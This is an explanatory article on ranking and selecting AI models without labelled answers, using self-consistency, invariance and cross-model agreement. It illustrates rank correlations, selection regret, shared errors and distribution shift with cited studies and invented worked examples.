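# Ranking and Selecting AI Models Without Labelled Answers, Using Consistency and Agreement

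## The problem of choosing a model without an answer key

Model selection is the choice of one trained machine-learning model from several candidates. The usual method is to run every candidate on inputs for which people have already written down the correct answers (the labels) and choose the model that is right most often. In unlabelled model selection, a user has a new task or dataset, called the target task, and several models that could do it, but no labels. Most methods replace accuracy with an unlabelled score, a number that depends only on a model's outputs. Researchers have proposed such scores for image classifiers, segmentation models (which outline the objects in an image), multimodal models that take in pictures and text together, and language models.

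A biology laboratory may have a folder of unannotated microscope images and need software to outline every cell. *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* (Talks, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, a public repository, hosts over 2.7 million models. For one set of cell images, Covid-IF, the paper considers five published candidates: three sizes of a general microscopy model called µSAM, a rival called Cellpose-SAM, and a small specialist network. Annotating enough images to compare candidates can take an expert weeks, especially in 3D, and the annotated sample may still not be representative. The models' published scores are not enough to choose between them either. In a related test on mitochondria, Talks and colleagues found that models with similar scores on their original data differed widely on new data, even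 when two of them shared the same training set.

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a team that wants a language model to answer questions over an internal knowledge base but has no labelled examples and does not trust the public benchmarks. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) notes that compliance rules and limits on proprietary data often stop financial firms from sharing the labels they have.

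### Estimating, ranking and picking

The laboratory can choose a model without knowing how accurate any of the candidates is. Estimating accuracy means giving one model a number, say 0.74, that is close to its true accuracy on the target task. Ranking means ordering the candidates from most to least accurate. Picking means naming the best candidate, or one nearly as good, so mistakes in ordering the weaker candidates don't matter.

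A method can rank models well without estimating their accuracy well, and vice versa. If a score is exactly 0.2 too high for every model, it is a poor estimate of accuracy but ranks the models perfectly. If every estimate is within 0.03 of the true accuracy, most people would call the estimates good, but they can still reverse the order of two models whose accuracies differ by 0.02.

Talks and colleagues also distinguish ranking from estimation. Their score does not have to equal any performance measure, as long as it preserves the order of the models. Ranking is easier than estimation, but without some assumption about how models err, no score computed without labels can guarantee the right order. *AgentSSL* (2026), a study of AI agents that write machine-learning programs, notes that the assumptions behind such scores may not hold consistently across datasets or models.

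### Why a public leaderboard may not settle it

The obvious shortcut is to choose the model that leads a public benchmark, and sometimes this works well. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) ranked 29 language models on native-language benchmarks and on translated versions of MMLU, a widely used English test. On three native benchmarks whose content overlapped with MMLU's, the native and translated rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.87 to 0.89 (1 is a perfect match) and the same top five models. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so general strength may explain part of the match.

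However, accuracy on one data distribution can be unrelated to accuracy on another, or even negatively related, as *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) notes from earlier work. *Ranked from Within* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that rankings of multimodal models transferred only weakly between benchmarks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.69 between public and hidden scores in the planning track, but in the execution track public scores did not predict hidden ones.

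A ranking can correlate strongly with another and still be a poor guide to the best models, as a German public-sector benchmark shows. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ranked 39 language models twice, once on public datasets only and once with their own internal datasets added. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.914 for summarization and 0.877 for question answering. Yet in summarization, 31% of the models moved five or more places, and the two top tens shared only seven models. In question answering, 41% moved that far, and the top tens shared only six. Some of the movement is probably noise, since one internal dataset has just 40 samples. But both rankings include the public data, which pushes the correlations up.

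Three mechanisms can produce such gaps. The first is a plain difference in subject matter. Apartsin and Aperstein compared model rankings across four specialised domains and found a mean Kendall correlation of only 0.19; the model with the best pooled score came first in just one domain. (Other models did the judging there, so the 0.19 includes whatever errors the judges made.)

Memorisation is another cause. Apartsin and Aperstein trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on 200 public science questions until it could recite the answers. It scored 1.00 on those questions, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 0.845. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 0.74 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.81. This was a deliberate worst case, and contamination does not always distort a ranking. *GIM* (2026) compared the public and private halves of one benchmark across 47 model configurations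 and found almost the same ordering, with a correlation of about 0.97. Familiarity with a test's format is a milder form of the problem. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that rankings on two sets of mathematics problems disagreed, but became much more similar after each model practised the task briefly.

Luck also affects rankings, since the top model on any leaderboard is there partly because it happened to suit that set of questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrected for this on 14 benchmarks. The correction changed the top score by more than one percentage point on seven of them, and on 12, several models belonged in the leading tier. Leaderboards therefore look useful for discarding weak candidates but much less useful for choosing among the best few, which is usually the choice a user still has to make.

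### Three signals that need no labels

Self-agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly with random sampling. The hope is that correct answers will recur in every sample while wrong answers will vary.

Invariance is how often a model's answer stays the same when the input changes in a way that should not alter the correct answer, such as adding slight noise to an image or paraphrasing a question. Talks and colleagues treat it as a sign that the new data are far from the model's decision boundaries, where its output switches from one class to another.

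Cross-model agreement is how often two models give the same answer to the same question. If models mostly make different mistakes, a model that often agrees with the others is probably often right.

These signals cost little compared with expert annotation. Tu and colleagues measured self-agreement from five random answers per question, and Talks and colleagues found that one altered copy of each image was enough to measure invariance. For cross-model agreement, *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) forms a reference answer from the agreement of several models and scores each candidate by how closely its predictions match that reference. But a wrong answer that one model repeats (a consistent error) raises its self-agreement or invariance just as a right answer would, and a wrong answer that several models give (a shared error)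 raises their agreement with one another.

### How researchers grade a ranking method

Nobody can check a ranking on the laboratory's own images, because those images have no labels. Researchers instead test ranking methods on datasets that do have labels. They score each candidate without using the labels, then use the labels to calculate each candidate's true accuracy and compare the two rankings. They repeat this on several datasets, and a user has to judge whether the new task resembles those datasets.

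Here is an invented example with five models.

| Model | True accuracy | Unlabelled score | Rank by accuracy | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.80 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.70 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.62 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rho works from the difference $d_i$ between each model's two ranks. With $M$ models and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)}.$$

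Models A and B are each one place off and the rest are ranked correctly, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs, and only A and B are in the wrong order, so $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.8$. If $p$ is the share of pairs in the right order, then $\tau = 2p-1$. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) also point out this relation in *Signal and Noise*. A tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0 means that half are, which is no better than chance.

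The method chose the wrong model even though both correlations are very high. Selection regret is the accuracy of the best candidate minus the accuracy of the chosen one, here $0.82 - 0.80 = 0.02$. Kay and colleagues evaluate selection using the equivalent difference in loss, and note that it can be measured only in benchmarking, where the true labels are available.

Regret can rise or fall while rank correlation stays the same. If the score had swapped D and E instead of A and B, rho and tau would have been the same, but the regret would have been zero. If A's true accuracy had been 0.95, rho and tau would again have been the same, but the regret would have been 0.15. Many papers therefore report a weighted Kendall's tau, which counts mistakes near the top more heavily. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a version in which a pair at true ranks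 $r$ and $s$ (counting from zero) has weight $1/(r+1) + 1/(s+1)$. Dividing by the total weight, so that a perfect ranking scores 1, gives 0.67 for swapping A and B and 0.90 for swapping D and E. Weighted tau still doesn't measure how far apart the accuracies are, so regret is needed as well. *NEX* (2026), which ranks variants of language models from their neuron activity, reports both an average correlation of 0.778 with accuracy and an average regret of 2.67 percentage points.

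How well a label-free score appears to rank models also depends on how accuracy is measured. *SPBench* (2026) tested such a score for models that process seismic recordings, with ten methods on three field surveys. The score's ranking had a mean Kendall correlation of 0.881 with the ranking by average error. When accuracy was measured as the share of predictions within a set tolerance of the reference, the correlation fell from 0.862 at a loose tolerance to 0.244 at a strict one. For a laboratory that needs precise outlines, a test that measured their precision would be more informative.

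### Which correlation a paper reports

"Consistency tracks accuracy" can refer to three different findings, and papers often run them together.

One is a correlation across questions for a single model, whose consistent answers are more often right than its other answers. Zhang and colleagues measured this on financial questions with two models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They found that about 34% of the low-consistency answers were wrong, against 6% of the high-consistency ones, which makes the odds of error about 8.2 times higher. However, 60% of all the errors were highly consistent, because most answers were. A finding like this helps a user decide which answers to check by hand, but not which model to use. Suppose model P answers 90% of questions consistently, and is right on 70% of those and 20% of the rest, for an accuracy of 0.65. Model Q answers only 70% of questions consistently,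 but is right on 95% of those and 40% of the rest, for an accuracy of about 0.79. Consistency is a strong sign of correctness within each model, but ranking the two models by consistency puts the worse one first.

Another is a correlation across tasks for a single model, in which the score falls on the datasets where the model's accuracy falls. This helps detect when a deployed model has met harder data. A fixed habit of the model, such as general overconfidence, affects every dataset alike and so barely weakens the correlation, but such habits differ between models and can hide differences in accuracy when the score is used to compare them. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested the same image-classification scores in both settings. A model's average confidence explained 86% of the variance in accuracy across test sets ($R^2$ of 0.863), but its mean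 Spearman correlation with accuracy across models was only 0.656. For a related score called energy, the figures were 0.795 and 0.416, and on the ImageNet-V2 test set its correlation across models was −0.23, a slight tendency to rank less accurate models higher. The two settings use different statistics and partly different datasets, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide.

Only a correlation across models on one task directly measures model selection, and even that can overstate how well a method works if the models are easy to rank. Singh and colleagues examined a standard benchmark for scores that predict how well image models will do after further training. Those scores use labels, but the same problem applies to scores that don't. The benchmark's 11 models included large and small versions of the same designs, and the large ones nearly always did better. A fixed ranking, ordered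 mostly by size and the same for every dataset, reached an average weighted tau of 0.91, while the best real method reached 0.57. When Singh and colleagues removed the larger versions, every method fell below 0.6 on all but two of the datasets.

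## What agreement can and cannot reveal about correctness

The argument for treating consistency as a sign of accuracy is that each question has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones. Two correct answers must therefore be the same, while two wrong answers will usually differ. So the more often answers agree, the more of them are right.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) hypothesizes that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same final answer more often than incorrect ones do. The paper used this idea to choose an answer by sampling several and taking the most common. Using it to choose a model also requires assuming that every candidate's wrong answers are scattered to about the same extent.

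Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, proved a formal version for crowd workers, which they call the Anna Karenina principle: good workers are all alike, but each bad worker is bad in their own way. Let $f_i$ be worker $i$'s error rate, $\mu$ the average error rate, and $\theta$ the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. Suppose that workers err independently, that each is equally likely to err on any question, and that all of them draw their wrong answers from the same distribution. Then worker $i$'s expected rate of disagreement with the others is

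$$E[\pi_i] = \mu + \bigl(1 - (1+\theta)\mu\bigr) f_i.$$

A worker's disagreement with the others rises linearly with its error rate as long as the average error rate $\mu$ is below $1/(1+\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the probability that two wrong answers match. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the $k-1$ wrong options, then $\theta = 1/(k-1)$, so with four options the average error rate must be below 75%. With two options it must be below 50%, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. Above the limit the ranking reverses, and the worst workers agree most with the rest.

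When the assumptions roughly hold, agreement can follow accuracy very closely. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had three language models infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. Across these settings, the models' agreement rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with their accuracy. But this correlation is across tasks, so it helps a researcher decide whether a task is feasible rather than which of the three models to use.

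### Questions with several acceptable answers

The prompt "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers. A model that always names the Royalists and a model that picks one of the two factions at random are both always right. But two samples from the first always match, while two from the second match only half the time.

The question comes from *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which tested how well 16 uncertainty measures separated good answers from bad ones. It built 539 sets of three matched questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. On a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect, a measure based on agreement between samples scored 0.511 on the single-answer questions, 0.386 on those with several answers, and 0.358 on a mix of the vague and single-answer questions.

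Questions with several valid answers can make a model that knows the subject look unsure, while vague questions make models look surer than they should, since the right response is to ask what the question means. These results are about which of a single model's answers to trust, but the same distortions can affect a comparison between models if some candidates vary their answers more than others. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) acknowledges that when a question has several distinct correct answers, models can also disagree without any of them being uncertain.

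Some questions have no settled answer. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) notes that human judges agree only 80% of the time on MT-Bench, a dataset in which they choose the better of two chatbot replies.

Even when a question has one right answer, correct answers agree only if the comparison counts equivalent forms, such as "0.5" and "one half", as a match. Grouping answers by meaning deals with this, but it doesn't help with the Civil War question, where the answers differ in meaning. In segmentation, two good outlines of a cell nearly always differ by a few pixels, so a yes-or-no match is useless and agreement has to be measured by degree.

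### Wrong answers that match

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that errors spread across different wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of one language model on hard science questions with four options. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, two wrong answers to the same question would match a third of the time. They matched 61% to 77% of the time.

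Different models can also share mistakes. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three language models diagnose why students were failing in 100 items from mathematics tutoring conversations. The models' agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.755 to 0.781, but their agreement with the consensus of human raters was only 0.524 to 0.597. Anyone who saw only the models' answers would have greatly overestimated how reliable the labels were. Before settling their differences, the human raters had agreed with each other less than the models did, so the human consensus may also be unreliable. If it is, that is another reason not to treat the models' agreement as a measure of accuracy.

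Meir and colleagues give a more general formula that shows what shared errors do. It measures error as squared distance from the truth, and worker $i$'s expected distance from the others is

$$E[\pi_i] = f_i + \mu - 2\langle b_i, b\rangle,$$

where $b_i$ is the worker's systematic error and $b$ is the average systematic error of the group. If the worker errs in the same direction as the group, the last term is positive and the worker looks better than they are. With no restriction on these biases, the formula guarantees very little. A worker with below-average error is sure to look better, in expectation, than one whose error is more than nine times the average, and no smaller multiple will do in general. For multiple-choice questions, where an error rate cannot exceed 100%, a multiple of nine is possible only if the average error rate is below about 11%.

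Conditional independence would rule out shared errors of this kind. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) proves that, under this condition, the classifiers' accuracies can be recovered from their predictions.

### What disagreement proves

Some conclusions need no assumption about how errors scatter. Suppose two models answer the same questions and differ on a fraction $d$ of them. If each question has one right answer, at least one of the models is wrong wherever they differ. Their error rates therefore satisfy

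$$e_A + e_B \ge d.$$

The difference in accuracy between the models also has a limit. Where they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only the questions on which they differ can separate them. At one extreme, A is right on all of those questions, and at the other, B is. Hence

$$-d \le \mathrm{acc}_A - \mathrm{acc}_B \le d.$$

If two models disagree on 60 of 500 questions, then $d = 12\%$. At least one model is wrong on each of those 60, so their error rates add up to at least 12%, and at least one model is wrong on 6% or more of the questions. Model A could be anywhere from 12 points more accurate than model B to 12 points less accurate. The 440 matching answers could all be right or all be wrong.

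Inconsistency therefore shows that at least one model has made an error, but consistency doesn't show how accurate either model is. Corrada-Emmanuel makes the same point about two experts. If they disagree, they cannot both be perfect, but if they agree completely, any pair of equal accuracy scores is still possible. The same reasoning applies to two runs of one model, or to its answers before and after a harmless change to the input.

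The limit on the accuracy gap is still useful for selection. If two candidates agree on 99% of the questions, choosing the less accurate one lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, so a user may as well take the cheaper model. This limit also holds when questions have several acceptable answers, because identical answers are either both right or both wrong. The limit on the sum of the errors does not hold for such questions, since two different answers may both be acceptable.

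Knowing more about where the two models came from adds little. Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, studied pairs of yes-or-no classifiers that one algorithm produces from independently drawn training sets. If such pairs disagree on a fraction $d$ of cases, the algorithm's average error is at least

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}.$$

For $d = 12\%$, the lower limit is 6.4%, barely more than the 6% from halving $d$, and the upper limit is 93.6%. An algorithm that always gives the same answer never disagrees with itself, however often that answer is wrong.

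### Two answers from the same model

A stronger link between agreement and accuracy needs a model of how errors arise. The simplest one supposes that a language model has the same probability $p$ of being right on every question, and that its wrong answers fall evenly on the other $k-1$ options. Two independent samples agree if both are right, which has probability $p^2$. They also agree if both are wrong, with probability $(1-p)^2$, and happen to choose the same wrong option, with probability $1/(k-1)$. So

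$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{k-1}.$$

With four options, a model's agreement with itself is 0.653 at an accuracy of $p = 0.8$ and 0.333 at $p = 0.5$. As long as $p$ is above $1/k$, the accuracy of random guessing, a more accurate model agrees with itself more. Below $1/k$, the relation reverses. A model that is always wrong but spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options also has an agreement of 0.333.

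In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) calculate the agreement expected from two independent models as $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)/(k-1)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' accuracies and $k$ is the number of answer options. They treat agreement above this baseline as a sign that the models make similar mistakes. But calculating the baseline requires labels to measure each model's accuracy. Without labels, high agreement could come from high accuracy or from similar mistakes.

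The formula fails once a model finds some questions harder than others. The table compares five invented models on four-option questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement between two samples |
|---|---|---|
| Right with probability 0.8 on every question, errors scatter evenly | 0.80 | 0.653 |
| Right with probability 0.5 on every question, errors scatter evenly | 0.50 | 0.333 |
| Always right on half the questions, always wrong on the rest, errors scatter evenly | 0.50 | 0.667 |
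| Always right on half the questions, repeats one wrong answer on each of the rest | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| Always wrong, errors scatter evenly | 0.00 | 0.333 |

Self-agreement does not indicate accuracy at all for the model that repeats its wrong answers. Its self-agreement is 1.0, so the formula would wrongly give it an accuracy of 100%. Ranking by agreement places it above the model with 80% accuracy, which results in a selection regret of 0.30.

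The model in the third row is more surprising. Its errors scatter exactly as the argument requires, yet it still beats the 80% model on agreement, 0.667 to 0.653. Its accuracy on each question is all-or-nothing, so its samples always match on the questions it gets right. To compare candidates by self-agreement, a user has to assume both that their errors scatter alike and that their uncertainty has a similar pattern across questions.

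### Answers that fit every possible truth

More samples and more models do not remove the problem. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show this for yes-or-no labels, such as whether a piece of text is toxic. They want to know $\theta$, the share of texts that are truly toxic, but have only the reports of language models. (This $\theta$ is unrelated to the one in the crowd-worker formula.)

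Let $u$ be a pattern of reports, such as "the first two models flagged the text and the third did not". Let $p(u)$ be how often the pattern occurs overall, $q_1(u)$ how often it occurs among toxic texts, and $q_0(u)$ how often among harmless ones. Then

$$p(u) = (1-\theta)\,q_0(u) + \theta\,q_1(u).$$

Only $p(u)$ is observable. One possibility is that the models respond to toxic and harmless texts in exactly the same way, so that $q_0 = q_1 = p$. The right-hand side is then $(1-\theta)p(u) + \theta p(u) = p(u)$ for any $\theta$. Every share from 0 to 1 therefore fits the data perfectly, no matter how many models there are, how many times each one answers, or how well they agree.

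Chen and colleagues show that assuming toxic texts attract at least as many flags as harmless ones does not narrow the range, because the numbers could still be equal. Only an assumption that requires the numbers to differ can narrow it.

The theorem is about the share of positive cases, so it does not by itself show that a model's accuracy could be anything or that models cannot be ranked, but a similar argument works for ranking. One possible answer key matches candidate A on every question, and another matches candidate B on every question. If the first key is true, A is perfect and B is worse. If the second is true, the reverse holds. The models' answers are the same in both cases, so any score that depends only on those answers gives the same ranking, which must be wrong in at least one case. Ranking the models without labels therefore requires some reason to think that one key is more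 plausible than the other.

Outside evidence about the models can supply that reason. Suppose earlier labelled data show that a model flags at least a share $a$ of toxic texts and clears at least a share $b$ of harmless ones. Let $m$ be the share of all texts that it flags. The toxic texts alone produce flags on at least $a\theta$ of all texts, so $m \ge a\theta$. At most, the model flags every toxic text and a share $1-b$ of the harmless ones, so $m \le \theta + (1-b)(1-\theta)$. Rearranging gives

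$$\frac{m+b-1}{b} \le \theta \le \frac{m}{a},$$

cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary.

Chen and colleagues try this on 1,000 texts for which experts had settled the true labels. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the texts as toxic. It caught 79.5% of the toxic texts and cleared 87.1% of the harmless ones. The bounds put the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%, and the true share was 65.0%. Allowing for sampling error in the two calibration rates widens the range to 46.8%–74.4%.

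Adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 did not narrow the range. Each gave a wider interval that contained GPT-4's, and using the full pattern of agreement among the three models left the range unchanged to four decimal places. In this example, agreement among the models added no useful information beyond the best model's calibration.

Calibration also helps to rank models. GPT-4 caught far more of the toxic texts than Claude-2 did (79.5% against 34.5%) and correctly identified slightly more of the harmless ones (87.1% against 86.3%). If those rates held on a new set of texts, GPT-4 would be more accurate regardless of how many were toxic. But the rates come from labels, and someone has to judge whether they still apply to the new texts.

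### When the data change

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data unless assumptions about how the data changed determine how labels depend on inputs there. This is true even for someone with complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs.

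An invented example shows how this affects ranking. In a laboratory's old images, half the cells are diseased, and 80% of the diseased cells and 20% of the healthy cells look dark. Model A labels dark cells diseased and bright cells healthy, while Model B labels every cell diseased. In a new batch, 74% of the cells are dark.

Perhaps the laboratory has imaged more dark cells, and a dark cell is still 80% likely to be diseased and a bright one 20% likely. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Then 64.4% of the new cells are diseased, and A is 80% accurate while B is 64.4% accurate. Or perhaps the disease has become more common, while diseased and healthy cells look the same as before. This is label shift, and 90% of the new cells must be diseased for 74% to be dark. A is still 80% accurate, but B is now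 90% accurate. The images and both models' answers are the same in the two cases, but A is the better model in the first case and B in the second.

Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of change in the data. A method can still work well on the changes that occur in practice. Their method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it on the old data equals the model's known accuracy on that data. It then estimates accuracy on the new data as the share of answers above the same threshold. Across a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

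## Agreement of a model with itself over repeated answers

Garg and colleagues need older labelled data to set their confidence threshold. Self-agreement needs only repeated answers from one model.

There are two common ways to measure self-agreement. The majority share is the fraction of samples that match the model's most common answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured it with 50 samples per question. Pair agreement is the chance that two samples match. If the model gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$, pair agreement is

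$$s = \sum_a p_a^2.$$

The two-sample formula in the previous section covers the special case where all wrong answers are equally likely. With many samples, the majority share approaches $m$, the largest of the $p_a$, and $m^2 \le s \le m$.

Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, gives a third way to score the same answers:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a.$$

The entropy of the sampled answers is 0 bits when they all match. When all $n$ answers differ, it is $\log_2 n$ bits, or 2.32 bits for five samples, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) notes.

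These measures are usually correlated, but they can rank two models differently. For example, Model A might give one answer 60% of the time and four others 10% of the time each, while Model B splits 55% to 45% between two answers.

| Model | Majority share | Pair agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.77 bits |
| B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.99 bits |

Model A is more consistent by majority share, but model B is more consistent by the other two measures. Majority share ignores how the minority answers are distributed, while entropy penalises a long tail of rare answers.

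None of these measures depends on which answer is right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate two things that a confidence score $g$ might predict: whether one sampled answer is right ($C = 1$ or $0$), and the chance $\mu$ that a sampled answer is right. The expected squared errors differ by the variance of correctness:

$$E[(g - C)^2] = (g-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu).$$

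If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $\mu$, two independent answers agree with probability $\mu^2 + (1-\mu)^2 = 1 - 2\mu(1-\mu)$. This agreement depends only on the variance of a single answer, $\mu(1-\mu)$, so a model that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 10% of the time both score 0.82.

### Confidence without repeated sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of an option, the user can read each answer's probability $p_a$ directly. The probability of the most likely letter is the majority share that endless sampling would produce. Its negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale.

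Image classifiers also produce a probability for every class in one run. The average confidence that Deng and colleagues tested is therefore the majority share a classifier would have if it drew its labels at random from its own probabilities. A classifier that labels every image "cat" with 99% probability would score 0.99. To catch such cases, Deng and colleagues also tested scores that reward variety across the dataset, such as

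$$H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average } H(\text{prediction}).$$

A classifier that gives every image the same "cat" prediction scores zero, because its average prediction is the same as its prediction for each image. A classifier that is certain about every image and divides the images evenly between two classes scores one bit. Scores that combined confidence with variety did better than scores based on only one of them, but they can mislead when most of the new data belongs to one class.

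With longer answers, a model's confidence can differ from its consistency. Confidence can understate consistency when the model's probability is divided between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Reasoning can make confidence overstate consistency. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a sum lead to 12 and half to 15. Two attempts agree only half the time, but once the model has written out its working, it may assign the final token a probability close to 1.

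A model can even give its wrong answers a higher average likelihood per token than its right ones. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tested how well various scores separate a model's wrong answers from its right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average negative log-likelihood per token scored 0.76 on olympiad problems but only 0.41 and 0.33 on two easier sets of mathematics problems. The scores below 0.5 mean that the model tended to be more confident per token when it was wrong. The total negative log-likelihood over all tokens scored 0.79 to 0.91 on the same three sets, probably because wrong answers tended to be longer.

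*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used token probabilities to estimate how often a model agrees with itself. The estimates worked well on data like that used to fit the conversion, but did worse than the raw probabilities on other mathematics problems, which suggests that the relation between likelihood and agreement changes from dataset to dataset.

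A score that is unreliable on single questions can still help estimate a model's accuracy over many. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained small classifiers on labelled answers from a few benchmarks to estimate a model's accuracy on others. The error in these estimates was almost unrelated to how well the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones within a benchmark ($R^2$ below 0.1). This is because averaging cancels out noise on individual questions, though it does not remove a model's general overconfidence.

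### Temperature, sample count and answer format

Temperature sets how random the sampling is. At temperature $t$, the model raises each token's probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of zero, it always chooses the most likely token, so every model agrees with itself perfectly and self-agreement cannot be used to rank models.

Temperature can also change the models' ranking. If the answers of Models A and B above are single tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises A's pair agreement from 0.40 to 0.81 but B's only from 0.51 to 0.52. A goes from looking less consistent than B to looking much more consistent. Using the same temperature for every model helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because training can sharpen a model's probabilities much as a lower temperature does. Ding suggests this may be one reason GPT-4.1 was more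 self-consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate.

With few samples, the measured majority share is too high on average. If a model answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, its true majority share is 0.5, but the average measured share is 0.69 with five samples and 0.56 with 50. A fair comparison between models therefore needs the same number of samples from each. The fraction of matching pairs is unbiased, even with two samples. Two samples on each of 1,000 questions give an average pair agreement with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so a user with many questions needs few samples of each. Users can also stop sampling early on easy questions. In a simulation on Ding's data, stopping once a consensus had formed cut the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 without raising the error rate of the majority answer.

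Answer format matters because it determines how often wrong answers match by chance. Ding used GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guesses match a quarter of the time on GPQA and almost never on AIME. In all six set-ups, the majority share correlated more strongly with correctness on AIME (Spearman correlations of 0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). Some agreement on option letters also comes from position bias, as two models chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was there.

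### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Free-text answers must be grouped by meaning before their matches can be counted. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) puts two answers in the same group if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups. It requires several sampled answers, so it takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as the entropy of the tokens in one answer, according to *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

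*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reduces computation by using only the share of samples that give the most common answer, which avoids the full grouping step. Answer format is another difficulty, because a user often cannot tell from a question whether a model will reply with a word or a paragraph. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) offers a single method of finding the majority answer for both formats, and adds at most 0.9% to the running time.

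Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as disagreement, but it cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats. *The Confidence Manifold* tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, but the values overlapped so much that the score separated right from wrong answers little better than chance (0.58 against 0.5). *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found semantic entropy better at ranking answers than at estimating the probability that each is right, and no type of score was best at both. Both tests compared answers within a single model, not between models.

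### Ranking multimodal models

In *Ranked from Within*, Tu and colleagues tested these scores on model selection. The main experiment used 32 multimodal models from different series, including InstructBLIP, InternVL and PaliGemma. Another 15 models share one training recipe, which would bring the total to the 47 given in the abstract, though the introduction gives 45. The models answered questions about images on nine benchmarks, four with multiple-choice answers (ScienceQA, AI2D, RealWorldQA and MMMU) and five with free-form answers (GQA, ChartQA, OCR-VQA, TextVQA and DocVQA).

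Two of the scores come from the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_J$ of the tokens in an answer:

$$\text{NLL}_{\max} = \max_j(-\log p_j), \qquad \text{NLL}_{\text{avg}} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log p_j.$$

For an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95, the maximum negative log-probability is 0.69, from the least likely token, and the average is 0.28. A lower value should mean a better model.

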